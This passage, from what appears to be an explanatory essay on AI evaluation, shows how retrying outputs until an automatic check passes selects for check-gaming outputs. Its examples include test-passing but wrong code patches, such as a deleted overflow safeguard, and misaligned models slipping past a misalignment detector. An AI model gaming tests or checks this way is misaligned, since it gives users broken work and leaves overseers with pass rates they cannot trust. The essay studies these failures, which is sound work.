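# How retrying AI outputs until a check passes selects for outputs that game the check

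## The retry loop and what passing a check tells you

A retry loop is a program that gets an output from an AI system, runs an automatic check on it, and tries again if the check fails. It stops when an output passes or when it reaches its limit on attempts. The check, which researchers also call a verifier, can be any automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an output, such as a set of software tests, a second AI model acting as judge, or a program that verifies mathematical proofs. A check is fixed if it stays the same from one attempt to the next. Retry loops are easy to build and need no change to the underlying model. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, attribute much of the enthusiasm for them to the fact that they can, in principle, keep generating solutions until one is correct. Developers also use retry loops to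 collect training data for reasoning models, keeping only the outputs that pass.

Coding assistants are an everyday example. A programmer asks for a function that counts the days between two dates, and the project has five tests, each with a pair of dates and the right answer. The assistant writes a function and runs the tests. One fails, so it writes another function. On the ninth attempt all five tests pass, the loop stops, and the programmer gets the function. That function may be correct. It may instead treat every year as 365 days long, an error the tests miss because none of the five pairs of dates spans a 29 February. Or it may just return the five expected answers from a table. The loop records five passed tests in all three cases.

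Cases like this suggest that a retry loop favours outputs that pass the check without doing the task, even when no part of the system is aimed at this. An output is *check-gaming* if it passes the check but fails the purpose the check stands for. The term doesn't imply blame, and it applies to the function that doesn't handle leap years as much as to the table of answers. If this is right, the pass rate will differ from true correctness, though people often treat them as the same. The pass rate is the share of tasks for which the loop finds an output that passes. True correctness is whether the output does the task, judged by a stronger standard than the check, such as a much larger set of tests or an expert reading the code.

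### Gaming with and without intent

A component of a system intends to game a check if it distinguishes the check from the task and chooses outputs in order to pass the check. A model meets this definition if it reads the test file, works out that a table of five answers will pass the tests, and writes the table for that reason. A model that writes 365 because its training left it prone to ignoring leap years does not, since the tests played no part in the choice. The loop doesn't meet the definition either. It keeps outputs because they pass, but it has no representation of the task separate from the check, so it can't distinguish the two.

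A rough way to tell these apart is to imagine replacing the five tests with five different ones while keeping the task the same. The careless model would still mishandle leap years at the same rate, but the other model would write a different table. Now suppose that a loop uses only *independent retries*, meaning that each attempt starts with no information about earlier failures, and that the generator never sees the tests. Replacing the tests would then change which outputs pass without changing the outputs the generator produces, so any gaming that comes out of that loop comes from selection.

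A model can still game the check intentionally when its attempts are independent. It might read the test file afresh on every attempt and write the table of answers on one attempt in fifty. The probabilities below also cover that case, because they depend on how often a flaw occurs and how often outputs with that flaw pass, not on why it occurs.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a well-known thought experiment about selection by a device that is not sentient and has no plan. The device, called an "Outcome Pump", contains a tiny time machine and resets time unless a specified condition holds. If you connect its sensors to a coin, set the condition to heads, and flip the coin, you will see heads. If the condition is too unlikely, the machine suffers a mechanical failure before the condition comes about, just as a retry loop can run out of budget before any output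 passes.

The pump also has a graded mode, in which the user attaches a different chance of a reset to each outcome instead of setting a yes-or-no condition. With a 99% chance of a reset on heads and 1% on tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times as often as heads. Yudkowsky's story uses this mode. The user is in a wheelchair and his elderly mother is inside a burning building, so he sets the pump to make a reset less likely the farther she is from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, far from the centre. If the user tries again and forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

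The pump also has a regret button as a safeguard, and any future in which the user presses it has a reset probability of nearly 1. In the story, a burning beam crushes the user before he can reach the button. The button is a second check, on whether the user complains, and this future passes it because the user is dead, even though nothing in the device intended his death.

Yudkowsky wrote the essay to argue that human values are too complex to write into a short wish, and he pointed out in a note added in May 2024 that the example is not literally about an AI. The same mechanism still applies to retry loops. A process that discards every outcome that fails a test and keeps the one that passes can produce a result that looks like the work of a malicious planner.

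*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a way to build AI safely that relies on such a loop. Drexler argues that very capable AI need not be a single agent with its own goals, and could instead consist of many services, each with a bounded task. His main example of a risky-looking service is engineering design. The core of his design system works "by iterative generate-and-test", which means it formulates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against objectives and constraints. No component has the job of improving its own structure or maximising some ranking of states of the world, and Drexler concludes that the classic dangers of a goal-seeking agent shrink or vanish. But generate-and-test is a retry loop, and if such a loop can pass check-gaming designs when no component intends it, then the components' lack of goals does not protect against a bridge that passes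 in simulation but falls down when built. Drexler does not claim that it would. He expects perverse interactions among services to be routine, asks for research on coupled services that begin to behave like agents, and surrounds the design core with human oversight and models that predict human disapproval. These safeguards are further checks in the loop, and how much safety they add depends on how often they err.

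### How likely a passing output is to be correct

Three numbers describe one attempt at one task. Let p be the chance that the output is correct. Let t be the chance that a correct output passes the check, so that 1 − t is the false-rejection rate. Let f be the false-acceptance rate, the chance that a wrong output passes. An attempt can pass in two ways: the output is correct and the check lets it through, with probability tp, or it is wrong and the check lets it through, with probability f(1 − p). The chance that a single attempt passes is therefore

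s = tp + f(1 − p)

and the share of passing outputs that are correct, called the *precision*, is tp/s.

The loop returns output y on attempt k when the first k − 1 attempts fail and attempt k produces y and passes. If the attempts are independent and each passes with probability s, this has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × P(y and pass). With no limit on the number of attempts, the total chance of returning y is the sum of these terms over every k. This geometric series equals P(y and pass)/s, which is P(y | pass), the chance of y given that the attempt passes. So a loop with unlimited independent retries gives the same distribution of outputs as generating a huge number of raw outputs, discarding the ones that fail, and drawing one of the rest at random.

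A budget of N attempts cuts the series short and multiplies everything by 1 − (1 − s)^N, the chance that at least one attempt passes. The chance that the loop returns a correct output is then

(tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for a slightly different procedure, in which the system draws all N outputs at once and submits one at random from those that pass. The proof gives each output a random arrival time, so choosing at random among the passing outputs is the same as taking the first to arrive, which makes the two procedures equivalent. The formula assumes that attempts are independent given the task. Iyengar notes that this can fail in practice if a model keeps producing the same or nearly the same answer.

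Suppose a model gets a task right one time in ten (p = 0.1), and the check accepts every correct output (t = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). Then s = 0.1 + 0.045 = 0.145, and the precision is 0.1/0.145, or 69%. The table shows this loop over many tasks with these values. Its last column is *coverage*, the chance that at least one attempt was correct, whether or not the loop returned that one.

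| Attempts allowed | Pass rate | Loop returns a correct output | Loop returns a wrong output | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 37.5% | 16.9% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 79.1% | 54.6% | 24.6% | 65.1% |
| 20 | 95.6% | 66.0% | 29.7% | 87.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 69.0% | 31.0% | 100% |

In every row, 69% of the passing outputs are correct, but the share of tasks that end in a pass rises with more attempts. The pass rate overstates true correctness by 4.5 percentage points with one attempt and by 31 with no limit. With no limit, nearly a third of the tasks end in a wrong output that passes the check, which hides a failure that would have been visible if no output had passed. A team that watches only the pass rate sees it climb from 14.5% to 100% and may conclude that the system has solved everything.

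Since t = 1 here, coverage equals the loop's success rate with a perfect check. The actual loop falls short of that by only 3.5 points at five attempts, but by almost 22 at twenty. Iyengar proves a general bound on this shortfall, proportional to N and to the false-acceptance rate. With few attempts the loop does almost as well as it would with a perfect check, while with many its success rate is limited by the precision. A trial with a handful of retries can therefore make a check look better than it will be with many.

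The ceiling is easiest to understand as odds. Before the check, the odds that an output is correct are p to 1 − p, and a pass multiplies them by t/f. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9 and a pass multiplies them by 20, which gives 20 to 9, or a precision of 69%. Halving the false-acceptance rate raises the precision to 82%, while a check that rejects half of all correct outputs lowers it to 53%. The number of attempts isn't part of the calculation, so using more computing power on retries leaves the precision at 69%. This is the core of the limit that Stroebl and colleagues describe. The exception is a check with f = 0, which they call an oracle, giving a proof checker as the example. Every output that passes such a check is correct, and a false rejection only means another attempt.

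The same reasoning limits how common any particular flaw can become. Take any set of outputs B, say all functions that mishandle leap years. Then

P(B | pass) = P(B and pass)/s ≤ P(B)/s,

because an output cannot be in B and pass more often than it is in B. So no flaw becomes more than 1/s times as common among accepted outputs as it was among raw ones, and it reaches that limit only if it always passes. In the example 1/s is 6.9. A flaw that appears in 1% of raw outputs and always passes makes up 6.9% of accepted outputs, or a little over a fifth of the wrong ones that get through.

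1/s is also the average number of attempts the loop needs to get a pass. If the loop averages two attempts, a flaw's share can at most double. If it averages a thousand, a flaw found in one raw output in ten thousand can make up a tenth of the outputs that pass. You can estimate this average from a log of attempts on a given task, without knowing p, t or f.

The bound also explains how the pump fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mother gets out alive in one possible future in a hundred, and that an explosion hurls her out in one in a hundred thousand. If the pump is set to the plain condition "she is outside the building", it returns each way of being outside in proportion to its original probability, so the explosion accounts for about one result in a thousand. But Yudkowsky's user asked for distance. If the graded setting makes a long flight through the air 10,000 times as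 likely to escape a reset as a walk to the pavement, explosions outnumber rescues by ten to one.

In graded mode, s is the average chance that an outcome escapes a reset. The bound still holds, but it may rule out almost nothing. Yudkowsky gives figures for using the pump with a machine that spits out money, where the chance of a reset is 99.999999% if the machine pays $10 and 99.99999% if it pays $100. For payouts in that range, 1/s lies between ten million and a hundred million. The plain condition can also fail badly if the good outcome is rare enough. If no firefighters are within reach and the chance of a rescue is one in a billion, the explosion is the more likely way out of the building, even when the condition doesn't mention distance.

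### The objection that retrying is only filtering

On one reading, these formulas count against the claim that retry loops favour check-gaming. The chance that the first pass comes on attempt k and is correct is (1 − s)^(k−1) × tp, and the chance that the first pass comes on attempt k, correct or not, is (1 − s)^(k−1) × s. Dividing one by the other leaves tp/s, which doesn't depend on k. So on a single task with independent retries, a pass on the tenth attempt is exactly as likely to be correct as a pass on the first. Repeated attempts don't weaken the check, though people tend to find this hard to accept when they see nine failures followed by a success.

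*Validating Against a Misalignment Detector Is Very Different to Training Against One* (MacDermott, 2025) makes this argument about a larger output, a whole AI model. Suppose developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, one whose aims match what its makers intend, and 90% of the ideas produce a misaligned one. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to circumvent, because for any misaligned model that fails it, a very similar misaligned model passes.

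One way to use this test is to build it into training, as a penalty for failing. MacDermott expects this to do almost nothing for alignment, because training nudges a detectably misaligned model into an undetectably misaligned one. The chance that a passing model is aligned stays near the original 10%. The other way is to run the test only after training, discard any model that fails, and start again with another random idea from the list. The odds of alignment begin at 10 to 90 and a pass multiplies them by 9, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. MacDermott concludes that Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it, does not apply to every way of optimising, and that resampling until a condition holds is an exception.

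The post illustrates the difference with an example in which Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and each tests for this by asking for a translation of one sentence. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate it, and the first to succeed speaks French. Bob puts up a poster around the corner that announces the prize and the sentence, and the first passer-by who wants the money looks up the translation with a chatbot. Alice samples from people who can already pass, whereas Bob lets people see the test in advance, so almost anyone can pass it. Bob's passers-by also meet the definition of intent given earlier, because they can tell the test from the thing it tests for and they act in order to pass. MacDermott's penalty term shows that the same result can occur without such intent, since training adjusts a model's internal numbers without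 anyone trying to win a prize.

The loop favours check-gaming outputs over outputs that fail, but it favours them over correct outputs only when the check rejects some correct ones. In the worked example, wrong outputs that pass make up 4.5% of the raw stream and 31% of what the loop accepts, an increase of 6.9 times. Correct outputs increase by the same factor, from 10% to 69%. False rejections make check-gaming outputs that always pass more common relative to correct ones by a factor of 1/t, where t is the fraction of correct outputs that pass. For example, a test suite that fails half of all correct solutions doubles the amount of always-accepted wrong code relative to correct code.

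If later passes are worth the same as earlier ones, and extra passes on the same task add nothing, the loop should stop at the first pass. Iyengar tried this in a simulation based on competition programming problems. Stopping at the first accepted program had about the same success rate as spending the whole budget on every problem, at 5% to 25% lower cost. However, the simulation drew its attempts from fixed success and error rates for each problem, which made them independent by design, so the result is not evidence that real attempts are independent.

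MacDermott acknowledges that the argument is weaker in some cases. If only 1% of ideas yield an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to just 2%, so the filter is close to useless even though it works as described. Several detectors that err independently could make up for this. In the coding example, adding a second check with the same 5% false-acceptance rate and independent errors would raise the precision from 69% to 98%. Independence is hard to achieve, however, since two sets of tests written by the same person may well both leave out leap years.

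A different objection, from a reader of the post, is that the training ideas may succeed or fail together. If alignment is easy, most of the list works, and if it is hard, none of it does and no number of fresh draws will help. *When Is It Better to Train on the Alignment Proxy*, a reply on the same forum, questions the sharp line between signals for training and signals for validation, because ordinary training objectives already contain many things that correlate with alignment. The coding assistant has a version of this problem. Its model may have learned from many programs that passed tests much like the five in the project, and its raw outputs may already lean towards code that such tests accept. The formulas still hold, but f may be high before the loop makes its first attempt.

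### Where the filtering result stops holding

The filtering result depends on every attempt having the same p, t and f, on the loop returning the first output that passes, and on later attempts using no information from earlier ones. Real systems violate each of these conditions, and each violation could make the original claim true.

The result holds for each task separately, but tasks differ in difficulty. Those still being retried at the tenth attempt tend to be the hard ones, where p is small and a pass is therefore less reliable. Across a whole batch, late passes can be less reliable than early ones even though reliability doesn't decline within any single task.

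Many systems also don't stop at the first output that passes. In *best-of-n* selection, the system draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, a measurable score that stands in for the quality people want. Reliability then depends on how often the highest-scoring outputs are correct. They may be correct more or less often than acceptable outputs in general, and Iyengar treats this as an empirical question. The Outcome Pump's graded setting similarly favors extreme outcomes.

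After a failure, most coding assistants feed the error message into the next attempt instead of starting afresh. A *guided retry* of this kind uses the check's verdict or score on earlier outputs, so the distribution of outputs changes as the loop runs. The false-acceptance rate on the tenth attempt may be very different from the rate on the first, and a value of 1/s measured on unguided attempts no longer limits how common a flaw can become. MacDermott concedes that ordinary validation in machine learning works partly this way, since developers use the scores of past ideas to choose the next ones and push for the highest score they can get. He still judges it much closer to random search than to training against the test, though he offers this as a plausible estimate, not a measurement.

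## Software patches searched for until the tests pass

Automatic software repair systems ran retry loops years before language models could write useful code. A *generate-and-validate* system takes a faulty program and its test suite, in which at least one test fails because of the fault. It tries small changes to the program, such as deleting a line or copying a statement from elsewhere in the code, and returns the first change, or *patch*, that makes every test pass.

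GenProg, RSRepair and AE, three early systems of this kind, are useful examples because they could not have intended to game the tests. They ran the tests and received the results, but they didn't read the tests, and nothing in them represented the program's purpose.

GenProg used the number of passed tests to decide which candidates to develop further, so its attempts were guided retries. But Qi, Long and colleagues pointed out in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) that for most of the faults GenProg worked on, only one test failed at the start. In those cases, a complete repair passed just one more test than the unrepaired program, so there were no intermediate scores to guide the search. RSRepair chose its changes at random, and its developers reported that it found patches faster than GenProg. In practice, both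 systems' attempts were close to independent retries.

### An audit of the reported fixes

The developers of all three systems used the same set of 105 faults in large open-source programs. They reported fixes for 55 faults with GenProg, 54 with AE, and all 24 that they tried with RSRepair. Qi and colleagues applied the patches, recompiled the programs, ran them on the test inputs, and compared the outputs with the correct ones. They then read each patch that passed and judged whether it removed the fault.

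| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults reported as fixed | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Patches that really pass the tests | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Passing patches that amount to a deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Faults correctly fixed | 2 | 2 | 3 |

GenProg's total fell from 55 to 2 partly because of the scripts that ran the tests. For libtiff, an image-file library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which a program returns when it finishes normally, and not whether the image it produced was correct. For php, the interpreter for the PHP language, the test script was itself written in PHP and ran on the newly patched interpreter. GenProg also ignored the part of the exit status that records a crash, so a patch could pass by making the interpreter crash while running the test script.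 Mostly because of errors like these, GenProg accepted 304 patches that fail at least one of the tests they had supposedly passed.

Those 304 patches also count as gaming the check, because a script that looks only at the exit code is still a check. A programmer can fix the script, but selection among patches that truly pass the tests is harder to deal with. Of GenProg's 110 such patches, five were correct, a precision of 4.5%. Software engineers use the term *patch overfitting* for this problem, in which a patch passes the tests the system ran but fails others.

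Nearly all of these patches passed the tests by removing functionality. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so a patch could pass by disabling the feature. In one libtiff case, a safeguard against integer overflow (a number growing too large for the space that holds it) was triggering when it shouldn't. One test exposed this, but no test checked that the safeguard triggered when it should. The patches deleted the safeguard, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine. Another patch left gzip, a compression program, unable to decompress any non-empty file.

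To see how much the elaborate search methods contributed, the auditors built Kali, a system that can only remove behaviour. It can make an "if" statement always take the same branch, make a function return early, or delete a statement. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the 105 faults and correct patches for three, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for two. Kali never had more than 1,700 candidate patches to search for any fault.

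These test suites had been good enough for human developers. A developer who knows what an overflow safeguard is for will rarely delete it to make a test pass, so nobody had much reason to write a test that would catch the deletion. The false-acceptance rate therefore depends on both the check and the kinds of wrong output the generator produces, and a rate measured on human-written patches may greatly underestimate the rate for machine-written ones.

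People can miss these errors too. In an earlier study, programmers answered maintenance questions about code containing GenProg's patches as accurately as they did for code with human-written patches, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues saw no indication that any of the programmers had noticed the patches were wrong. They suggest the result is less surprising given that most of the patches just delete code.

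Two of the auditors, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, were also developing rival repair systems, so there is reason to check their judgments closely. Most of the evidence is easy to check, though. The auditors published a test that each wrong patch fails, and GenProg's own developers had assembled the set of faults. However, 36 of the 105 "faults" in that set were deliberate changes to what a program did, with nothing to repair. A different group tried GenProg, Kali and a third system on 224 faults in Java programs, examined 42 passing patches by hand, and found that only eight were undoubtedly correct.

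### How rare correct patches are

Low precision could mean that the tests are bad or that correct patches are scarce. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied both possibilities by examining every patch that their own systems, SPR and Prophet, could produce.

SPR and Prophet first rank the program's statements by how likely they are to contain the fault, favouring those that run in failing tests and not in passing ones. They then apply a fixed list of changes to the top 200, such as swapping one variable for another or adding a condition to an "if" statement. An added condition might be "count equals 7", where 7 is a value the variable had during a failing test. Such a condition can single out the failing test's input without changing the results of the other tests. So some candidate patches are likely to pass whether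 or not they fix anything, even though neither system is designed to fool a test.

The study covered the 69 real faults in the set and 16 versions of the search space for each, 1,104 in total. The versions differed in how many statements the systems could change (100, 200, 300 or 2,000) and in which kinds of change they could make. Long and Rinard looked for correct patches in every space. For the 24 faults that had a correct patch in at least one space, they ran both systems on all 16 versions, for up to 12 hours each, and recorded every patch that passed the tests.

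For 45 of the 69 faults, no search space contained a correct patch. The other faults usually had one, and none had more than four. In the parts of the spaces that the systems managed to search, patches that passed the tests typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one.

The exception was php, where the ratio was in the tens. For three of the php faults, every patch that passed was correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to php's larger test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while the other seven programs have between 12 and 773. The programs differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the explanation fits how tests filter patches.

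With its standard settings, Prophet found 2,564 passing patches for programs other than php, and seven of them (0.3%) were correct. For half of the passing patches to be correct, the tests would have to reject all but seven of the 2,557 wrong ones, cutting the false-acceptance rate by a factor of about 365. For php, 18 of 285 passing patches were correct, so a factor of about 15 would be enough.

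Searching a larger space to find more correct patches made the results worse. The table shows Prophet's results for all the faults that had a correct patch in the search space. The middle column is for searches with the standard 200 statements and a wider range of conditions, such as "less than" and comparisons between two variables. The last column is for searches with 2,000 statements and all the extra kinds of change.

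| Prophet's search space | Standard | Wider conditions | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| First passing patch was correct | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| A wrong patch passed first | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| No patch passed within 12 hours | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The largest search space contained correct patches for five more faults than the standard one, but Prophet returned a correct patch for nine fewer when searching it. Long and Rinard give two reasons. A larger space has more candidates to test, and for seven faults Prophet found no passing patch within the 12-hour limit. A wrong patch can also pass before the search reaches the correct one, which they call blocking.

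The middle column separates the two. The wider conditions added no correct patches for new faults and caused no timeouts, but they added thousands of wrong patches that passed. The number of faults correctly fixed fell from 15 to 11, entirely because of blocking. This is consistent with the earlier result that more attempts leave precision unchanged, because that result assumes the mix of candidates stays the same, whereas here wrong passing patches increased much faster than correct ones.

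### Stronger tests and better ranking

Qi and colleagues tested whether stronger tests would stop GenProg from producing wrong patches. They repaired the scripts, added tests to catch every wrong patch GenProg had found, and repeated each run that had produced one. The new runs gave 13 patches, for two of the faults, and all 13 were wrong in ways the added tests didn't catch. The researchers then wrote two more tests and ran GenProg again, and it produced no patches.

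A likely explanation is that GenProg had no correct patches to find. SPR's search space contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 faults, and only three of those patches are also in GenProg's space. When the chance p of a correct output is zero, precision is zero however good the check is, and lowering the false-acceptance rate only makes the loop return nothing instead of a wrong patch. That is still better for users, because the fault stays visible.

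Changing the order in which a system tests candidate patches can help when correct ones exist. SPR orders them by rules its developers wrote by hand, such as trying changes to conditions before other kinds of change. Prophet learns its order from correct patches written by human programmers. It extracts features of each patch, such as how the change relates to the surrounding code and what the rest of the program uses the affected values for. It uses these features to estimate how likely each new candidate is to be correct, and tests the most likely ones first.

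With the standard search space, the first patch to pass was correct for 11 of the 69 faults with SPR and for 15 with Prophet. For GenProg, the number was one. Long and Rinard also calculated the results for a developer who reads up to ten passing patches for each fault and stops at the first correct one. Outside php, the developer would review 45 patches in Prophet's order and find correct ones for five faults. In a random order, the developer could expect to review 76 and find correct ones for about two. On the php faults the ranking made little difference, with 11 correct patches found in Prophet's order and an expected 10.4 in a random one.

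So the ranking mattered most where the tests were weakest. It helps because it adds information missing from the tests about what real fixes tend to look like. The search still accepts the first patch that passes, but correct patches are less rare among those it tries first. Even with Prophet's ranking, though, wrong patches still blocked 11 correct ones in the largest search space.

### Patches by language-model agents

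Coding agents built on language models now do the work that GenProg was meant to do, and do it much better. The usual benchmark for them is SWE-bench, a set of tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the agent a real bug report or feature request and the project's code from that time. The agent submits a patch, and the benchmark runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, taken from the developers' own change resolving the issue. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks chosen with the help of 93 professional developers, who screened out vague descriptions and tests that looked likely to reject valid fixes, though some such tests remain.

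Those developers missed some tasks whose tests were too weak. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write extra tests, looked for agents' patches that behaved differently from the project's own fix, and reviewed the differences by hand. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. That rate covers only tasks with weak tests, so it isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark.

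The same team found a fault much like the one in GenProg's scripts. SWE-bench uses the log of each test run to determine which tests passed, but its log parser failed to recognise many tests. Fixing the parser exposed 79 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had counted as passing. Across SWE-bench Verified and another subset, SWE-bench Lite, the two problems together had let through 345 wrong patches.

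*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched more aggressively and found many more errors. A language model wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to reject them. The strengthened test suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the agent had to pass a database password to a program that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other kinds of value to text.

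The team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the added tests wrongly required details specific to the developers' own fix. They corrected these tests by hand. Even without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches. The extra tests from *UTBoost* reject only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, so the measured share of wrong patches depends heavily on how thoroughly someone tests for them. The strengthened tests also lowered agents' scores on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark where the best agent solves fewer than half of the tasks. Scores there fell by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

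METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used human reviewers as a stronger standard than the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), it had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without telling them which patches came from an AI. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

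Maintainers rejected some patches because they broke other code or didn't resolve the issue, but they also rejected patches that solved the problem but were verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions. Those patches don't game the check if the task is only to fix the bug. Minor complaints probably don't explain all the rejections, because METR got similar results when it counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. Still, the share of patches that are actually wrong could be well below half.

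None of these three studies measures the effect of retrying against SWE-bench's tests. The agents in METR's study had one attempt at each task and got no feedback from a reviewer. Leaderboard entries also contain one patch per task, and the tests that score it are hidden from the agent. But some agents choose among several candidate patches before they submit one. Agentless generates up to 40 candidates and uses a test it wrote itself to help choose between them. Trae Agent, part of the system that led the leaderboard before the stronger tests were applied, also uses tests to select among candidates.

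The SWE-bench figures give the share of passing patches that are wrong, which is one minus the precision. Independent retries against the same tests would add passes mostly on the harder tasks, so the overall share would probably rise above a fifth.

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) ran a retry loop on tasks of this kind. For each of 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they used existing systems to have the same language model write one patch and one test. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the patches passed their test on the first try, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. For the other 220 tasks, they showed the model the test and the error output and asked it to revise the patch or the test, up to 15 times.

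With Claude, the loop produced 22 more passes, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, an older model, 13 out of 22 failed. One of Claude's eight successes was on a task that already had a correct patch before the loop began, and the loop broke two other patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five tasks. The share of tasks that passed the generated tests rose by almost five percentage points, while the share that passed the hidden tests rose by about one. The hidden tests also have gaps, so some of the apparent successes may be wrong.

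Of the new passes, 64% were wrong, about three times the share among the first passes. Guided retries could have caused this, since the model was revising its code to satisfy a test it could see. However, the loop included only tasks where the first patch had failed its test, so these were probably harder tasks, on which a pass is less reliable anyway. Ahmed and colleagues also ran a version in which the model learned only whether the patch had passed, without seeing the test or the error details. Even then, eight of Claude's 14 new passes (57%) were wrong, though the numbers are too small to show whether hiding the test helped.

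## Code resampled until unit tests pass

Ahmed and colleagues ran a loop that mixed the effect of feedback with the effect of harder tasks. Independent retries involve no feedback, so if late passes are less reliable than early ones, selection must be responsible.

### How coverage grows with attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each of several hundred maths and programming problems, and 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite. Their results are a major reason people have high hopes for resampling. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct produced at least one passing patch for 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which used stronger models, reached 43% with a single attempt. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small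 model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. But the Pythia models, an older family, solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts.

Retrying with a cheap model can also cost less than using an expensive one. Five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for about $11 in total, while one attempt per task with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

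The growth was smooth enough to describe with a formula. Brown and colleagues fitted most of their curves with

c ≈ exp(a × k^b),

where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27% for five attempts, not far from the measured 29.6%, and only 65% for 1,000 attempts. So each further gain takes many more attempts than the last.

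If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, coverage after N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Coverage across many tasks climbs towards 100% much more slowly because some tasks are harder than others. In Iyengar's example from the same data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the maths benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them at least once. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

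On the coding tasks, Brown and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests. The 56% is therefore a pass rate, and it includes any wrong patches that passed. A programmer fixing a new bug wouldn't have these tests, because they depend on a finished fix.

Brown and colleagues reported that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks had *flaky* tests, meaning that the same patch could pass on one run and fail on the next. Two of these tasks involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The developers' fixes sort the items, but some of the model's patches don't, so they pass only when the items come out in the right order. Resampling until a flaky test passes selects for luck as well as correctness, because a patch that passes one run in ten will get through eventually if the model keeps writing it. However, the overall results stayed about the same when the researchers removed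 the flaky tasks.

### Judging the passes with a second set of tests

Measuring how many passing programs are wrong requires a stricter standard than the loop's own check. Stroebl and colleagues used two older benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, which ask for short Python functions and provide a limited set of tests for each. Another group had already written much more extensive tests for the same tasks, called HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the check and the extended tests as the measure of true correctness.

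The researchers collected programs from models ranging from CodeGen-6B, a small early code model, to GPT-4o. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. For Command Light, a weak model that often produced no passing program, they collected 1,000 per HumanEval task. They excluded tasks where programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. They also excluded 28 MBPP tasks where every program that passed the original tests, from every model, failed the extended ones, which suggested that the extended tests were faulty. This left 150 HumanEval and 321 MBPP tasks.

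One HumanEval task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote this:

```python
def get_positive(l: list):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The function keeps the positive numbers but also converts each one to an integer. It passes the original tests because they contain only integers, which the conversion doesn't change. It fails the extended tests, which include decimals, because it turns 2.5 into 2 and 0.5 into 0, which isn't positive. The conversion doesn't help the function pass the original tests, so there's no reason to think the model added it for that purpose.

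Stroebl and colleagues read ten random wrong passes and found other logic errors, programs that mishandled an empty input, and programs that were too slow for the extended tests' time limit. Some of these are debatable. For example, the task descriptions often don't say what to do with an empty list, so raising an error may be reasonable. Wrong passes were concentrated in tasks with weak tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

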